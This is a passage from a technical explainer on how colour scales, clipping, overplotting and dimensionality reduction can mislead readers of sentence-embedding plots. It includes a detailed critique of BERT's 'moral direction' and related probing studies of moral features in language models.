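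The students marked a healthy region by mistake only six times in the whole study, so nearly all the errors were misses. Yet their confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the scales. With 21 people, the study could have failed to detect a small difference, but the rainbow group did not realise how much it had missed.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unevenness, though. The diverging scale coloured the low-stress regions red, and those were the regions the students were looking for. Doctors whom Borkin and colleagues had interviewed earlier noticed that red stands out and suggested reversing the rainbow so that low stress would be red. The study didn't include a reversed rainbow, so some of the improvement may come from showing the target in the most eye-catching colour.

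In *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists' Objective and Subjective Performance*, Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among 39 climate scientists reading maps. The scientists were more accurate at judging how much two values differed when the scale's lightness changed steadily in one direction, but such scales gave no advantage for comparing spatial patterns. They still preferred the rainbow scale and felt most accurate with it, although they judged differences in value poorly when using it.

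Liu and Heer (2018) showed people a reference colour and two others from the same scale, and asked which of the two was closer to the reference. People did this well with viridis and badly with a rainbow scale. Readers of a sentence plot make the same kind of comparison when they judge whether an ambiguous sentence has a score nearer to the fair sentences or the unfair ones.

Reda's results favour colourful scales for a different task. In the main experiment, 68 people each completed 36 trials. Each trial showed six smooth maps of high and low values. Four came from the same underlying pattern. In the fifth the large masses had moved, and in the sixth one of three small bean-shaped ripples had changed. People had to pick the map that didn't belong, and either altered map counted as correct. Reda had adjusted the two changes beforehand, using viridis, so that people found each about 58% of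 the time when it was the only one present.

| Scale | Type | Groups of colour names | Correct answers that chose the large-scale change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | rainbow | 6 | 87.2% |
| Blue-orange | diverging | 6 | 77.8% |
| Viridis | sequential, several hues | 4 | 59.6% |
| Blue | sequential, one hue | 2 | 50.2% |

People using the colourful scales were also more likely to find either altered image. These four scales differ in lightness as well as hue, so Reda ran a second experiment with three versions of a scale called cubehelix, which turns through the hues while getting steadily lighter. With half a turn, about half of the correct answers were for the large-scale change. That share rose to 69% with one and a half turns and 78.7% with two and a half. Since lightness rose in nearly the same way in all three versions, the number of distinct hues is the likely cause. *Color Nameability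 Predicts Inference Accuracy in Spatial Visualizations* (Reda, 2021) had already linked how accurately people draw conclusions from such images to how easily they can name the colours.

Reda concludes that colourful scales help people see the overall distribution but make local detail harder to see. The evidence for the loss of detail is weaker, because people could choose only one image per trial. They may have chosen the local change less often because the large-scale change stood out more, even if the local change was as visible as before.

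Readers will probably notice a large-scale pattern, such as fair sentences lying on the left, sooner in blue and orange than in shades of blue. But a colourful scale may make a local pattern easier to miss, such as a small pocket of fair sentences about prison inside the unfair region. Every trial in Reda's main experiments contained two real differences, so the results do not show how often a colourful scale leads people to report a pattern that isn't there, but plots with shuffled colours can test this.

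A third experiment let 70 people switch freely between the blue and blue-orange scales, with only one altered image per trial. The half who switched often were right 63.7% of the time, against 38.3% for the others. Participants chose how often to switch, and the frequent switchers also spent longer on each trial (23.3 seconds against 16.4), so some of the difference may reflect effort. But showing the same plot in two scales is easy and may well help.

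Specialists still disagree about rainbow colour scales. In *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) argue that rainbow scales have some advantages that the usual design rules overlook, and that they suit certain applications. Course slides from the University of Washington (2026) present Liu and Heer's result alongside Reda's, with the conclusion "Task matters!" The best scale does seem to depend on the task. The colours in a plot of sentences have to show both the overall arrangement and the exceptions to it, and no single scale in these experiments was best at both.

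### Limits and midpoints

The limits of a colour scale are the scores that get its first and last colours. Plotting software usually sets them to the lowest and highest scores in the data, so even scores that barely differ span the full range of colours.

Suppose each sentence is coloured by its cosine with the phrase "it was fair", and all the cosines lie between 0.70 and 0.80. This can easily happen with a crowded embedding model such as E5-large. If the colour scale is fitted to that range, a gap of 0.02 between two sentences covers a fifth of the scale, and one sentence might appear green and the other yellow. The same gap would cover a fiftieth of a scale from 0 to 1, and a hundredth of a scale from −1 to 1, on which the two sentences would look identical.

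Wide colour limits can also mislead, because they can hide a gap of 0.02 that may be meaningful in a model whose embeddings are all close together. Whether the gap is meaningful depends on how much the score varies between sentences that should not differ in fairness. If neutral sentences about the weather also have cosines anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, a gap of 0.02 is not unusual.

Automatic limits cause more trouble when an author compares several plots. Suppose the scores range from 0.70 to 0.80 in one layer of a model and from 0.20 to 0.90 in another. If each plot has its own limits, both use every colour, and fairness looks equally pronounced in the two layers although the range is seven times as wide in the second. Plots that compare layers, or a model before and after training, need the same limits, or scores in a unit that makes the plots comparable.

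Clipping means setting the colour limits inside the range of the data, so that all scores beyond a limit get the colour at that end of the scale. This is often sensible. If a thousand sentences score between −1 and 1 and one scores 9, automatic limits squeeze the thousand into a fifth of the scale. Clipping at 1 spreads them over the whole scale.

Clipping a colour scale can make a gradual change look like two separate groups. If fairness scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the scale is clipped at −0.1 and 0.1, nine in ten sentences get one of the two end colours. If the scores also rise from left to right, the plot appears to have a fair region and an unfair region with a narrow border between them, although there is no gap in the scores.

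A diverging scale also needs a midpoint. The University of Washington slides advise using such a scale only if the data have a meaningful midpoint, and giving that point a neutral colour. Software that puts the midpoint halfway between the limits can break this rule without the author noticing. If fairness scores run from −0.2 to 0.8, the automatic midpoint is 0.3, and a sentence scoring 0.2 gets a pale version of the unfair colour.

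Zero can also be the wrong midpoint, as the shared component in Fitz's score showed. Human ratings from 1 to 7 have a natural midpoint at 4 if the raters' instructions call 4 neutral. Placing the midpoint at an average rating of 5.2 would colour a sentence rated 5 as slightly unfair, although its raters considered it slightly fair. An author who cannot explain why one value is neutral should use a sequential scale.

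Even a well-chosen midpoint makes the sentences around it harder to see. Students in Borkin and colleagues' study did best with a diverging scale on flat diagrams, and the few low-stress regions they still missed were generally the smallest, with values close to the midpoint. In a fairness plot, the pale points near the midpoint are the ambiguous sentences, which are often the most informative. White points on a white background can disappear, so that a strip containing many points between the fair and unfair sentences looks empty. A grey midpoint or a thin outline around each point prevents this.

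### Colouring by rank

Rank scaling replaces each score with its place in the order from lowest to highest, so equal parts of the colour scale contain equal numbers of sentences. Outliers have little effect on the scale, but the colours no longer show how far apart two scores are.

Rank scaling exaggerates differences between middling scores when the scores follow a bell curve. Half of such scores lie within 0.67 standard deviations of the average, a band about 1.35 standard deviations wide. An ordinary scale running from three standard deviations below the average to three above gives this band 22% of the colours. Rank scaling gives it 50%, which more than doubles the contrast between sentences with scores near the average and reduces the contrast between those with extreme scores.

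Rank scaling can also hide a real division. If 50 sentences have scores between −1 and −0.8, and another 50 have scores between 0.8 and 1, an ordinary scale leaves the middle 80% of its colours unused, and the two groups are obvious. Rank scaling gives the 50th and 51st sentences neighbouring colours, although their scores are at least 1.6 apart, so the colours run smoothly from one end to the other and suggest a continuous score. Clipping can cause the opposite error by making a continuous score look like two groups.

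### Points on top of points

In a plot of thousands of sentences, many points overlap, and points drawn later cover earlier ones. The software usually draws them in the order of the rows in the data file, so if the file lists all the fair sentences first, the unfair ones end up on top.

Drawing order can create a false pattern. Suppose one sentence in ten is unfair, and fair and unfair sentences are mixed at random across the plot. In the crowded centre, ten points lie on top of one another at each spot, while at the edge each point stands alone. If the unfair sentences are drawn last, a spot in the centre looks fair only if all ten of its sentences are fair, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So about 65% of the spots in the centre look unfair, compared with 10% at the edge, and the plot appears to have an unfair core surrounded by fair sentences.

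Drawing the points in random order removes this bias. The visible point at each spot is then a random one of the ten, and 10% of the spots look unfair both in the centre and at the edge. But the other nine points are still hidden, so the reader can't tell a mixed spot from a uniform one.

Transparent points show some of the points beneath them, but their colours blend. On a rainbow scale, red over green gives a dull yellow, which is also the colour of a score between the two, so a high-scoring sentence over a middling one can look like two fairly high-scoring sentences. On a diverging scale from blue to red, the blend is purple, which doesn't appear on the scale, so readers can recognise it as a mixture. Separate small plots for low, middling and high scores avoid blending between the groups.

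Two colours that are easy to tell apart on a large patch can look the same on points a few pixels wide. The key beside a plot is a large patch, so a reader may see ten distinct steps in the key but only four or five among the points. Szafir (2018), in *Modeling Color Difference for Visualization Design*, points out that most guidelines for choosing colours rest on intuition or on experiments with large, uniform patches in ideal viewing conditions, whereas charts often use small marks. The evenness of a scale such as viridis, which its designers calculated from a model of colour vision, is also less certain for tiny points.

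### Averages and painted backgrounds

Some plots give one colour to many sentences. Mapper graphs usually colour each node by the average score of its sentences, and plots that divide the plane into small hexagons usually do the same for each hexagon. A node with 25 sentences scored +1 and 25 scored −1 has an average of 0, so it gets the same colour as a node with 50 sentences scored 0. The first node contains clearly fair and clearly unfair sentences that the clustering failed to separate, while the second contains neutral sentences. The standard deviation of the scores distinguishes them, since it is 1 in the first node and 0 in the second.

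When every label is either +1 (fair) or −1 (unfair), as in Fitz's panel of human judgements, a node with average label a has a share of (1 + a)/2 fair sentences. A fifth of the sentences in a node at 0.6 are therefore unfair, even though the node looks strongly fair.

The score of a single sentence may itself be an average. If three of five raters call a sentence fair (+1) and two call it unfair (−1), its score is 0.2. The score would also be 0.2 if all five rated it very slightly fair, at 0.2 on a finer scale. A node's colour shows the average of its sentences' scores, so it hides both disagreement between raters and differences between sentences.

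Small groups also tend to have the strongest colours by chance alone. If fair and unfair labels are equally common and unrelated to the vectors, the average over n sentences typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for a node of 4 sentences and 0.1 for a node of 100. A ring of small, vivid nodes around a few large, pale ones may therefore reflect only the number of sentences in each.

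An interpolated background extends the colours to places where there are no sentences. The software estimates a score for every spot from the nearest points and colours it accordingly. Suppose a plot has one group of sentences on the left, all scored −1, and another on the right, all scored +1, with nothing in between. Linear interpolation produces a smooth transition through neutral, as if ambiguous sentences filled the gap. Giving each spot the score of its nearest sentence instead produces a sharp border halfway between the groups, and the data give no reason to prefer either picture.

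In a projection from hundreds of dimensions, an empty spot has no single correct colour. The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) from the first section land on the same spot when a plot keeps only the first two coordinates. If the score is the third coordinate, their scores are 5 and −5, and a background based on averages would give the spot the colour for 0. An author who wants a background should leave it blank where no sentences are nearby and draw the points on top of it.

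### What to put beside the plot

Readers can allow for most of these effects if the author gives a few more details. The author should use the key to give the limits and midpoint in numbers, explain the choice of midpoint, and say whether the scores were clipped or ranked. A histogram of the scores along the key shows how many sentences have each colour. It would show that the cosines lie between 0.70 and 0.80, that rank scaling hides a gap in the middle of the scores, and that heavy clipping leaves a large share of sentences beyond the limits.

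Any mark that represents several sentences should show how many there are and how widely their scores vary. A small histogram inside each large node can show the spread, as can a second copy of the graph coloured by standard deviation. In that copy, the node of 25 fair and 25 unfair sentences would be easy to tell apart from the neutral one.

The most useful addition is an ordinary scatter plot without colour, with the score on the vertical axis and position along one axis of the projection on the horizontal. People judge heights more accurately than colours, and this plot has no colour scale that could create an apparent border. It also makes a weak relation harder to overrate. If position and score are both bell-shaped and have a correlation of 0.5, two thirds of the sentences are above average on both or below average on both. A coloured plot can make this look like two regions with some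 noise, while the scatter plot shows a broad, tilted cloud with no gap. If the score was calculated from the position itself, as u·x along the plotted direction u, all the points fall exactly on a straight line.

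## BERT's moral direction and the choice of an axis

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022) plotted human judgements of actions against the actions' positions along one direction in BERT's embeddings. They call this BERT's "moral direction". Actions that people approve of, such as greeting a friend, mostly lie towards one end, and actions such as killing people lie at the other. The correlation between judgements and positions was 0.78 for one group of people and 0.79 for another.

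The correlations are good evidence that the embeddings contain something close to human approval. Whether this is morality is less clear, because a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant actions could produce much the same plot. The actions chosen to define the axis make it hard to tell morality from pleasantness.

### From verbs to an axis

Schramowski and colleagues built the axis from a list of verbs. The description of the method gives 54 verbs, but the supplement lists 64: 24 positive ones such as "smile", "hug" and "thank", 24 negative ones such as "harm", "murder" and "misinform", and 16 others, from "eat" and "travel" to "lie" and "steal". They put each verb into ten questions, among them "Should I …?", "Is it allowed to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". They embedded the questions with a Sentence-BERT version of BERT-large and averaged the ten vectors for each verb. They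 then ran PCA on these averages and took the first component as the unit vector u. The moral score of any phrase with embedding x is u·x divided by the absolute value of u·x for "kill people", the most extreme phrase, so that scores run from −1 to 1.

PC1 explained 25.64% of the variance, which Schramowski and colleagues incorrectly call "the majority". The next two components had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.03 and −0.01), so the agreement is specific to PC1. When they applied the same procedure to the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained only 12.11% of the variance, not much more than the second (7.86%), and they found no single moral direction.

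### What the human ratings add

A first group of raters, 29 students in Darmstadt, answered yes or no to 117 questions such as "Should I kill time?" Of these, 23 asked about a verb alone, 82 added context, and 12 used "be", "become" or "have", verbs whose moral value depends almost entirely on what follows them. The second group was 234 online workers from ten countries. An action's human score is 1 if everyone answered yes and −1 if everyone answered no.

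Fitz also had human judgements, but didn't report how well they matched the fairness score. Schramowski and colleagues do report the match, and they computed their axis without using the ratings. The agreement depends on the embedding. Averaged GloVe vectors correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the Universal Sentence Encoder did better but had trouble with actions in context. So the human ratings support the claim that approval can be recovered, at least roughly, from BERT's sentence embeddings.

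However, every verb in the published list of questions except "acknowledge" is also one of the 64 seeds. The contexts are new, but the study provides little evidence about verbs that were not used in the PCA.

A selection of the published scores shows how rough the agreement is:

| Action | Moral score | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
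| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

People approve of savings about as much as of greeting someone, but savings has a moral score of 0.2 and greeting someone has 0.8. There can be many such errors even with a correlation of 0.78, because most of the correlation can come from the gap between approved and disapproved actions. Suppose half the actions are approved and half are not, and the moral score and the human score are both +1 for approved actions and −1 for the rest, plus independent noise with standard deviation s. The covariance is then 1 and each variance is 1 + s², so the correlation is 1/(1 + s²). With s = 0.53 the correlation is 0.78,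 although the two scores are unrelated within each half. Schramowski and colleagues present the score as a way to rank actions, which also requires agreement among the approved actions and among the disapproved ones, but they report no correlation for either group.

### How the seed verbs select the axis

PCA finds the direction in which its input varies most, so the choice of input strongly affects the result. Suppose that verbs have a tone of −2 (nasty), 0 or +2 (nice), with nice and nasty ones equally common, and that another property, such as how physical the action is, has a variance of 1. In a list of common verbs where one in ten has a strong tone, the variance of tone is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so PC1 follows physicality. In a list where 48 of 64 verbs have a strong tone, the variance of tone is 0.75 × 4 = 3, so PC1 follows tone, even though the model and its vectors are the same.

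Schramowski and colleagues took their positive and negative seed verbs from lists that an earlier method had produced. That method scored a verb by comparing the embedding of a question about it with the embeddings of answers such as "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". Because an embedding method had already sorted the seeds into good and bad, one would expect their first component to separate good from bad.

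They also tried three sets of 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs. The first component explained between 14.1% and 15.5% of the variance, well below the 25.64% for the chosen seeds. Its correlation with the students' ratings was 0.64 for one set, 0.60 for another and −0.01 for the third. Schramowski and colleagues use these results to justify their choice of seeds, and the results do show that the choice matters. But in two of the sets, the direction in which randomly drawn verbs varied most agreed fairly well with human approval. This is better evidence than the result with the chosen seeds that BERT's embeddings are organised by something like approval, although three sets are too few to show how often random verbs produce such a direction.

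In another check, they replaced the seeds with different verbs from the earlier method's lists of things to do and not to do. The first components from the two sets of verbs had a correlation of 0.92, so the axis doesn't depend on particular verbs. But because the new verbs came from the same source, the check doesn't show what kind of difference between good and bad verbs the axis follows.

### Morality or pleasantness

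Many of the positive seeds have little to do with morality. Nobody has a duty to cuddle, relax or cheer. "Cuddle" shares a pleasant tone with "thank" and "volunteer". *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), which applied the method to other languages, describes the seeds simply as verbs with positive and negative connotations.

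PCA can't separate two properties that always occur together in its input. Suppose the embedding of an action contains Ma + Tb, where M is its moral value (+1 or −1), T is its tone (+1 or −1), and a and b are fixed vectors. If M = T for every seed, the seeds vary along a + b, and PC1 will point that way if nothing else varies more. M and T also agree for most new actions, so the axis works for them whether it mainly follows moral value or tone. For an action that is pleasant but wrong (M = −1, T = +1), the score is proportional to (a + b)·(b − a) = ‖b‖² − ‖a‖², which is positive, and therefore incorrect, whenever b is longer than a.

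As with Fitz's fairness score, we can tell the readings apart only by using actions of this kind. Both the seeds and the test questions should include them. If the seeds contain equal numbers of pleasant right, pleasant wrong, unpleasant right and unpleasant wrong actions, subtracting the average wrong action from the average right one cancels b and leaves a.

The wording of the questions has a limited role in making the axis moral. If the embedding of "Is it allowed to steal?" is roughly a vector for "steal" plus a vector for the question, averaging over the ten questions adds the same vector to every verb, and PCA removes it by centring. The questions affect the axis only to the extent that the embedding departs from this sum. In the human study, the correlation rose slightly when Schramowski and colleagues scored the actions without the questions.

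Their best reply to the claim that the score measures tone is that it responds to context. "Killing" scores −0.9 but "killing time" scores 0.4, so the score depends on more than the unpleasant verb. They also scored 966 pairs of sentences from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios. In each pair, a small change makes an acceptable act unacceptable. For example, one pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person, both 100 feet away. The acceptable sentence scored higher in 84% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

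This rules out the simplest version of the tone reading, in which the score adds up the tone of individual words. The score could still reflect the tone of whole sentences, because shooting a person is more unpleasant to read about than shooting a paper target, and killing time isn't unpleasant. In "helping a thief", the word that makes the act wrong, "thief", also has a bad tone.

Another experiment used the moral score to filter text from GPT-2, removing possible next words that would take the sentence's score below 0. The share of unprompted tests in which GPT-2 produced at least one toxic passage fell from 43% to 7%. Toxicity here means rude or disrespectful language, which a filter for unpleasant tone would also catch. The scores came from BERT and the text from GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show that either model uses the direction in its own processing.

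### Other languages, negation and misleading words

Hämmerl and colleagues repeated the procedure in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese, with translated verbs and questions. They first averaged the token vectors of ordinary language models. Then they trained models the way Sentence-BERT is trained, on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows how the models' scores correlate with the human ratings from the original study. mBERT and XLM-R are multilingual, and the single-language rows use a different model for each language.

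| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, plain average | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, plain average | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models, plain average | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

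The result holds in other languages, but in most cases only after sentence training. This weakens the claim in the title of Schramowski and colleagues' paper, which is about pre-trained language models, because their embeddings had also gone through this extra training. Learning to recognise contradictions may well move sentences with opposite evaluations apart, though Hämmerl and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Models without sentence training may still contain the information in a later component, since dominant directions often take up the first one.

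They also scored film subtitles that exist in two languages, and inspected the 500 pairs with the largest differences for each comparison of models. This procedure finds the worst errors but doesn't show how common they are. In English, "Traitors like you!" had a positive score in two models, 0.19 in one and 0.72 in the other, probably because "like you" usually expresses affection. In German, XLM-R gave "Pures Gift" (pure poison) a score of 0.65, perhaps because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". "Ich erwürg dich!" (I'll strangle you!) scored 0.90. These scores seem to depend more on single words, sometimes misunderstood, than on the actions described.

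A related weakness is that BERT sometimes handles negation badly, as Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge. Hämmerl and colleagues encountered this problem when they scored the statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard survey of moral attitudes. They removed "not" and "never" from two statements and reversed the sign of the score by hand. Some other statements, which condemned a bad act, scored strongly negative, although people who share the condemnation would agree with them. The embedding apparently reflected the bad act more than the disapproval of it. Even after Hämmerl and colleagues reworded these statements too, the scores didn't match the pattern of human answers from any country.

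### Moral judgement and other kinds of judgement

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) compares morality with other standards inside text generators. It uses pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In the moral pairs, one phrase is morally better, such as comforting rather than mocking a crying child. Other pairs differ by the standards of prudence, aesthetics, evidence or etiquette, such as greeting rather than avoiding the host of a party. Another group describes things or situations in which nobody's conduct is at issue. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

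Liga and colleagues intervened on 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt ended in "is" or "is morally", and they measured how much higher the model scored positive next words such as "right" than negative ones such as "wrong". They ran the model on the worse version of a pair, but replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the better version. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.) The resulting change in the score difference is that head's effect. They had already picked ten heads per model for their effect on an older set of moral pairs, and then measured these heads' share of the total effect on the new pairs.

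The ten heads' share was no larger on moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette or prudence, which is evidence that they are not specialised for morality. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it. The same heads mattered for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person. In all 14 models, adding a single direction to the hidden vector shifted moral judgements, other judgements of conduct, and plain descriptions of good and bad.

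That is close to what the tone reading predicts, although these models are text generators, and BERT's sentence embeddings could differ. The pairs also test general evaluation, which is wider than emotional tone, since a badly supported conclusion is bad without being upsetting. But the models do have some specifically moral information. When prompted to say what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or exchanging the direction for this category weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and had less effect or none on other pairs. So moral content seems to be recoverable and to have a small effect on the models' judgments, which mostly rely on information shared with other standards.

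Liga and colleagues also found that an apparent response to moral content can be a response to a word in the prompt. They had located 91 learned features in Llama-3.2-1B that were active on moral prompts, which ended in "morally", but not on neutral prompts, which didn't. When they replaced "morally" with "typically", the features' average activation on the moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007. When they made the neutral prompts end in "morally", average activation on those prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096. Schramowski and colleagues avoided this particular problem by using the same ten questions for every verb.

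### Six moral categories in OLMo

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fits a separate moral direction for each of the six categories in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, a language model wrote 40 moral sentences and 40 neutral ones matched to them in length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to tell moral from neutral sentences in 32 of these pairs, using averaged hidden vectors from OLMo-2 1B, an open text generator, and took the probe's weights as the direction. These directions separate moral from neutral subject matter, whereas Schramowski and colleagues' axis separates good actions from bad ones.

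At layer 7, the average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26. For six non-moral probes trained the same way (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), it was 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral categories are distinct but share a component, and that this component is moral compared with the non-moral set. The average for the moral directions rose from 0.06 in the untrained model to 0.34 during early training, so the shared component isn't simply a product of the method.

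The shared component could still be emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty, betrayal and degradation are all more upsetting than their neutral partners. Including sentiment among the six non-moral properties doesn't test this, because 0.013 measures how similar properties such as sentiment, tense and grammaticality are to one another, and there is no reason to expect them to be similar. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap and describes the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral partners, adding "we did not run it here". The control could use six emotional subjects without wrongdoing, such as illness, storms and accidents. If their directions also had an average cosine near 0.26, the shared component would probably be emotional.

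The choice of neutral sentences also affects the cosine. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral properties with one common set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. If every direction is a difference aᵢ − c with the same c, and the vectors are unrelated and equally long, the dot product of two directions is about ‖c‖² and each squared length is about 2‖c‖². Their cosine is therefore about 0.5, whatever the six properties are. Matched partners avoid this, but a repetition with 30 published moral vignettes again used a common neutral set, so the high cosines it found between categories (0.42 to 0.62) are weak support for a shared moral component.

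The vectors also don't cluster by the six categories. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the larger OLMo-2 7B's vectors for the moral sentences without using the labels, the agreement between clusters and categories was at most 0.03, where 1 is perfect. Probes detected the moral sentences of each category almost without error, but a plot of the same vectors coloured by category would probably look mixed.

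### Why a fitted axis separates noise

When an author uses labels to choose an axis and then plots the same sentences on it, the labels will separate even if the vectors are pure noise. Truth directions fitted in later studies carry the same risk. This problem doesn't affect the plot of human ratings against BERT's first component, because Schramowski and colleagues computed that component without the ratings.

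Suppose we draw two classes of n vectors from the same distribution, in which all d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let D be the difference between the class averages. Each coordinate of an average has variance 1/n, so each coordinate of D has variance 2/n, and the squared length of D is about 2d/n. If we project the vectors on u = D/‖D‖, the gap between the projected averages is u·D = ‖D‖, or about √(2d/n), while the standard deviation within each class is still about 1.

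In Reblitz-Richardson's study, d is 2,048 and n is 32, which gives a gap of √128, or about 11 standard deviations. A coloured plot of those 64 random vectors would show two tight groups, far apart. Held-out random vectors are independent of u, so their expected gap is zero.

Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the effect smaller. The same calculation then gives √(2p/n), where p is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. For BGE-base, with p about 118 and n = 32 sentences per class, pure noise still produces a gap of 2.7 standard deviations. A border halfway between the two averages would put about nine in ten of the sentences used to fit the axis on the correct side.

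The formula holds for a difference of averages but not exactly for trained probes like Reblitz-Richardson's. However, a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers fitted to 64 examples can also separate noise. The probes' accuracy on held-out sentences shows that they found something real. It was between 94% and 100% at most layers, which means one error or none, since each category had only 16 held-out sentences.

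However, a probe can be highly accurate even if its direction is imprecise, and the cosines between categories depend on the directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore drew 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with repeats, trained a new probe on them, and measured the cosine between its direction and the original one. Reblitz-Richardson did this 200 times and counted a direction as stable if the average cosine was above 0.8. The averages ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, and nearly all those from layer 6 upwards were above 0.8.

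For a difference of averages, pure noise comes close to this threshold of 0.8. Resampling adds a random vector to D, roughly perpendicular to D and about as long as the noise already in it. If f is the share of D's squared length that is noise, resampling multiplies the squared length by 1 + f, and the cosine between the old and new directions is 1/√(1 + f). If D is all noise, f is 1 and the cosine is still 0.71, only because both directions come from the same sentences. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to f = 0.56, so more than half of the squared length of a "stable" direction could be noise. Two separate sets of 32 pairs would then give directions with a cosine of only 1 − f, or 0.44.

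Independent noise in two directions pulls their cosine towards 0, so it can't have produced the component that the moral categories share, which supports one of Reblitz-Richardson's conclusions. But noise can make the categories look more distinct than they are, which weakens another. If about half of each direction's squared length were noise, the measured cosine of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of about 0.5. The figure for the trained probes may be higher or lower than this estimate, and new sets of sentences would settle the matter better than resampling the old ones. The 30 vignettes were such a set, and their directions had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21 with the original ones for the same categories. With only five vignettes per category, noise could account for much of the disagreement.

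## How t-SNE and UMAP create and erase clusters

Unlike BERT's moral axis, the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot are not fixed directions with a meaning that a reader could investigate. Both methods arrange points on a plane so that sentences close in the full space are close on the plot, and they give little weight to long distances. The resulting maps often show crisp, separate clusters, but t-SNE can draw such clusters even when the groups in the data barely differ. A map in which each cluster has its own colour is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model groups sentences by the coloured property. t-SNE can also mix groups that a simple rule would separate.

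### t-SNE step by step

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. It calculates one table of similarities from the full vectors and another from the plot, then moves the plotted points to make the tables match.

1. For sentences i and j with embeddings xᵢ and xⱼ, compute the affinity p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²), where k runs over all sentences except i. The affinities of sentence i to all the others add up to 1.
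2. Choose each width σᵢ so that the affinities of sentence i have the perplexity that the user has set.
3. Average the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of sentences.
4. Give every sentence a starting position yᵢ on the plot, either at random or from PCA, and compute the plot's own affinities: qᵢⱼ is 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) divided by the sum of this quantity over all pairs.
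5. Move the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is zero when the two tables are identical.

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with a substantial affinity to a sentence. Formally, it is 2 to the power of the entropy (in bits) of the sentence's affinities, so a sentence with equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest has a perplexity of 30. Users commonly choose one value between 5 and 50 for the whole plot. A high value can erase small groups. If only 20 sentences are about prison and the perplexity is 50, σᵢ has to grow until sentences on other subjects also get a substantial affinity, and those sentences pull the prison sentences towards them.

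The divergence penalises plotting neighbours far apart much more than plotting distant points close together. A pair of neighbours plotted far apart, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, adds 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023. A pair of distant points plotted close together, with the values reversed, contributes −0.0023. The second pair raises the total only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a high value for one pair leaves less for the others.

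The formula for q is meant to solve what van der Maaten and Hinton called the crowding problem. Hundreds of sentences can all be equally far from one another in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but in a plane at most three points can. The function 1/(1 + d²) falls off much more slowly than the exponential in the first step, so moderately distant pairs can move far apart on the plot. Suppose a sentence has one neighbour at distance σ and another at 3σ. Their affinities differ by a factor of e⁴, about 55. If the nearer one is at distance 0.5 on the plot, the other has to be at 8.2 to match that ratio, so a threefold difference in distance becomes a sixteenfold one, which opens up white space between clusters.

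There are usually many layouts that no small step can improve, and the starting positions affect which one the algorithm reaches. Most software multiplies all the p values by a constant, often 12, during the first few hundred steps. This phase, called early exaggeration, pulls neighbours into tight groups before the rest of the layout settles.

### How UMAP differs

In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) assume that the data lie evenly on a curved surface if each neighbourhood has its own unit of distance. Real data are rarely even, so the algorithm rescales distances around each point to make the data look even.

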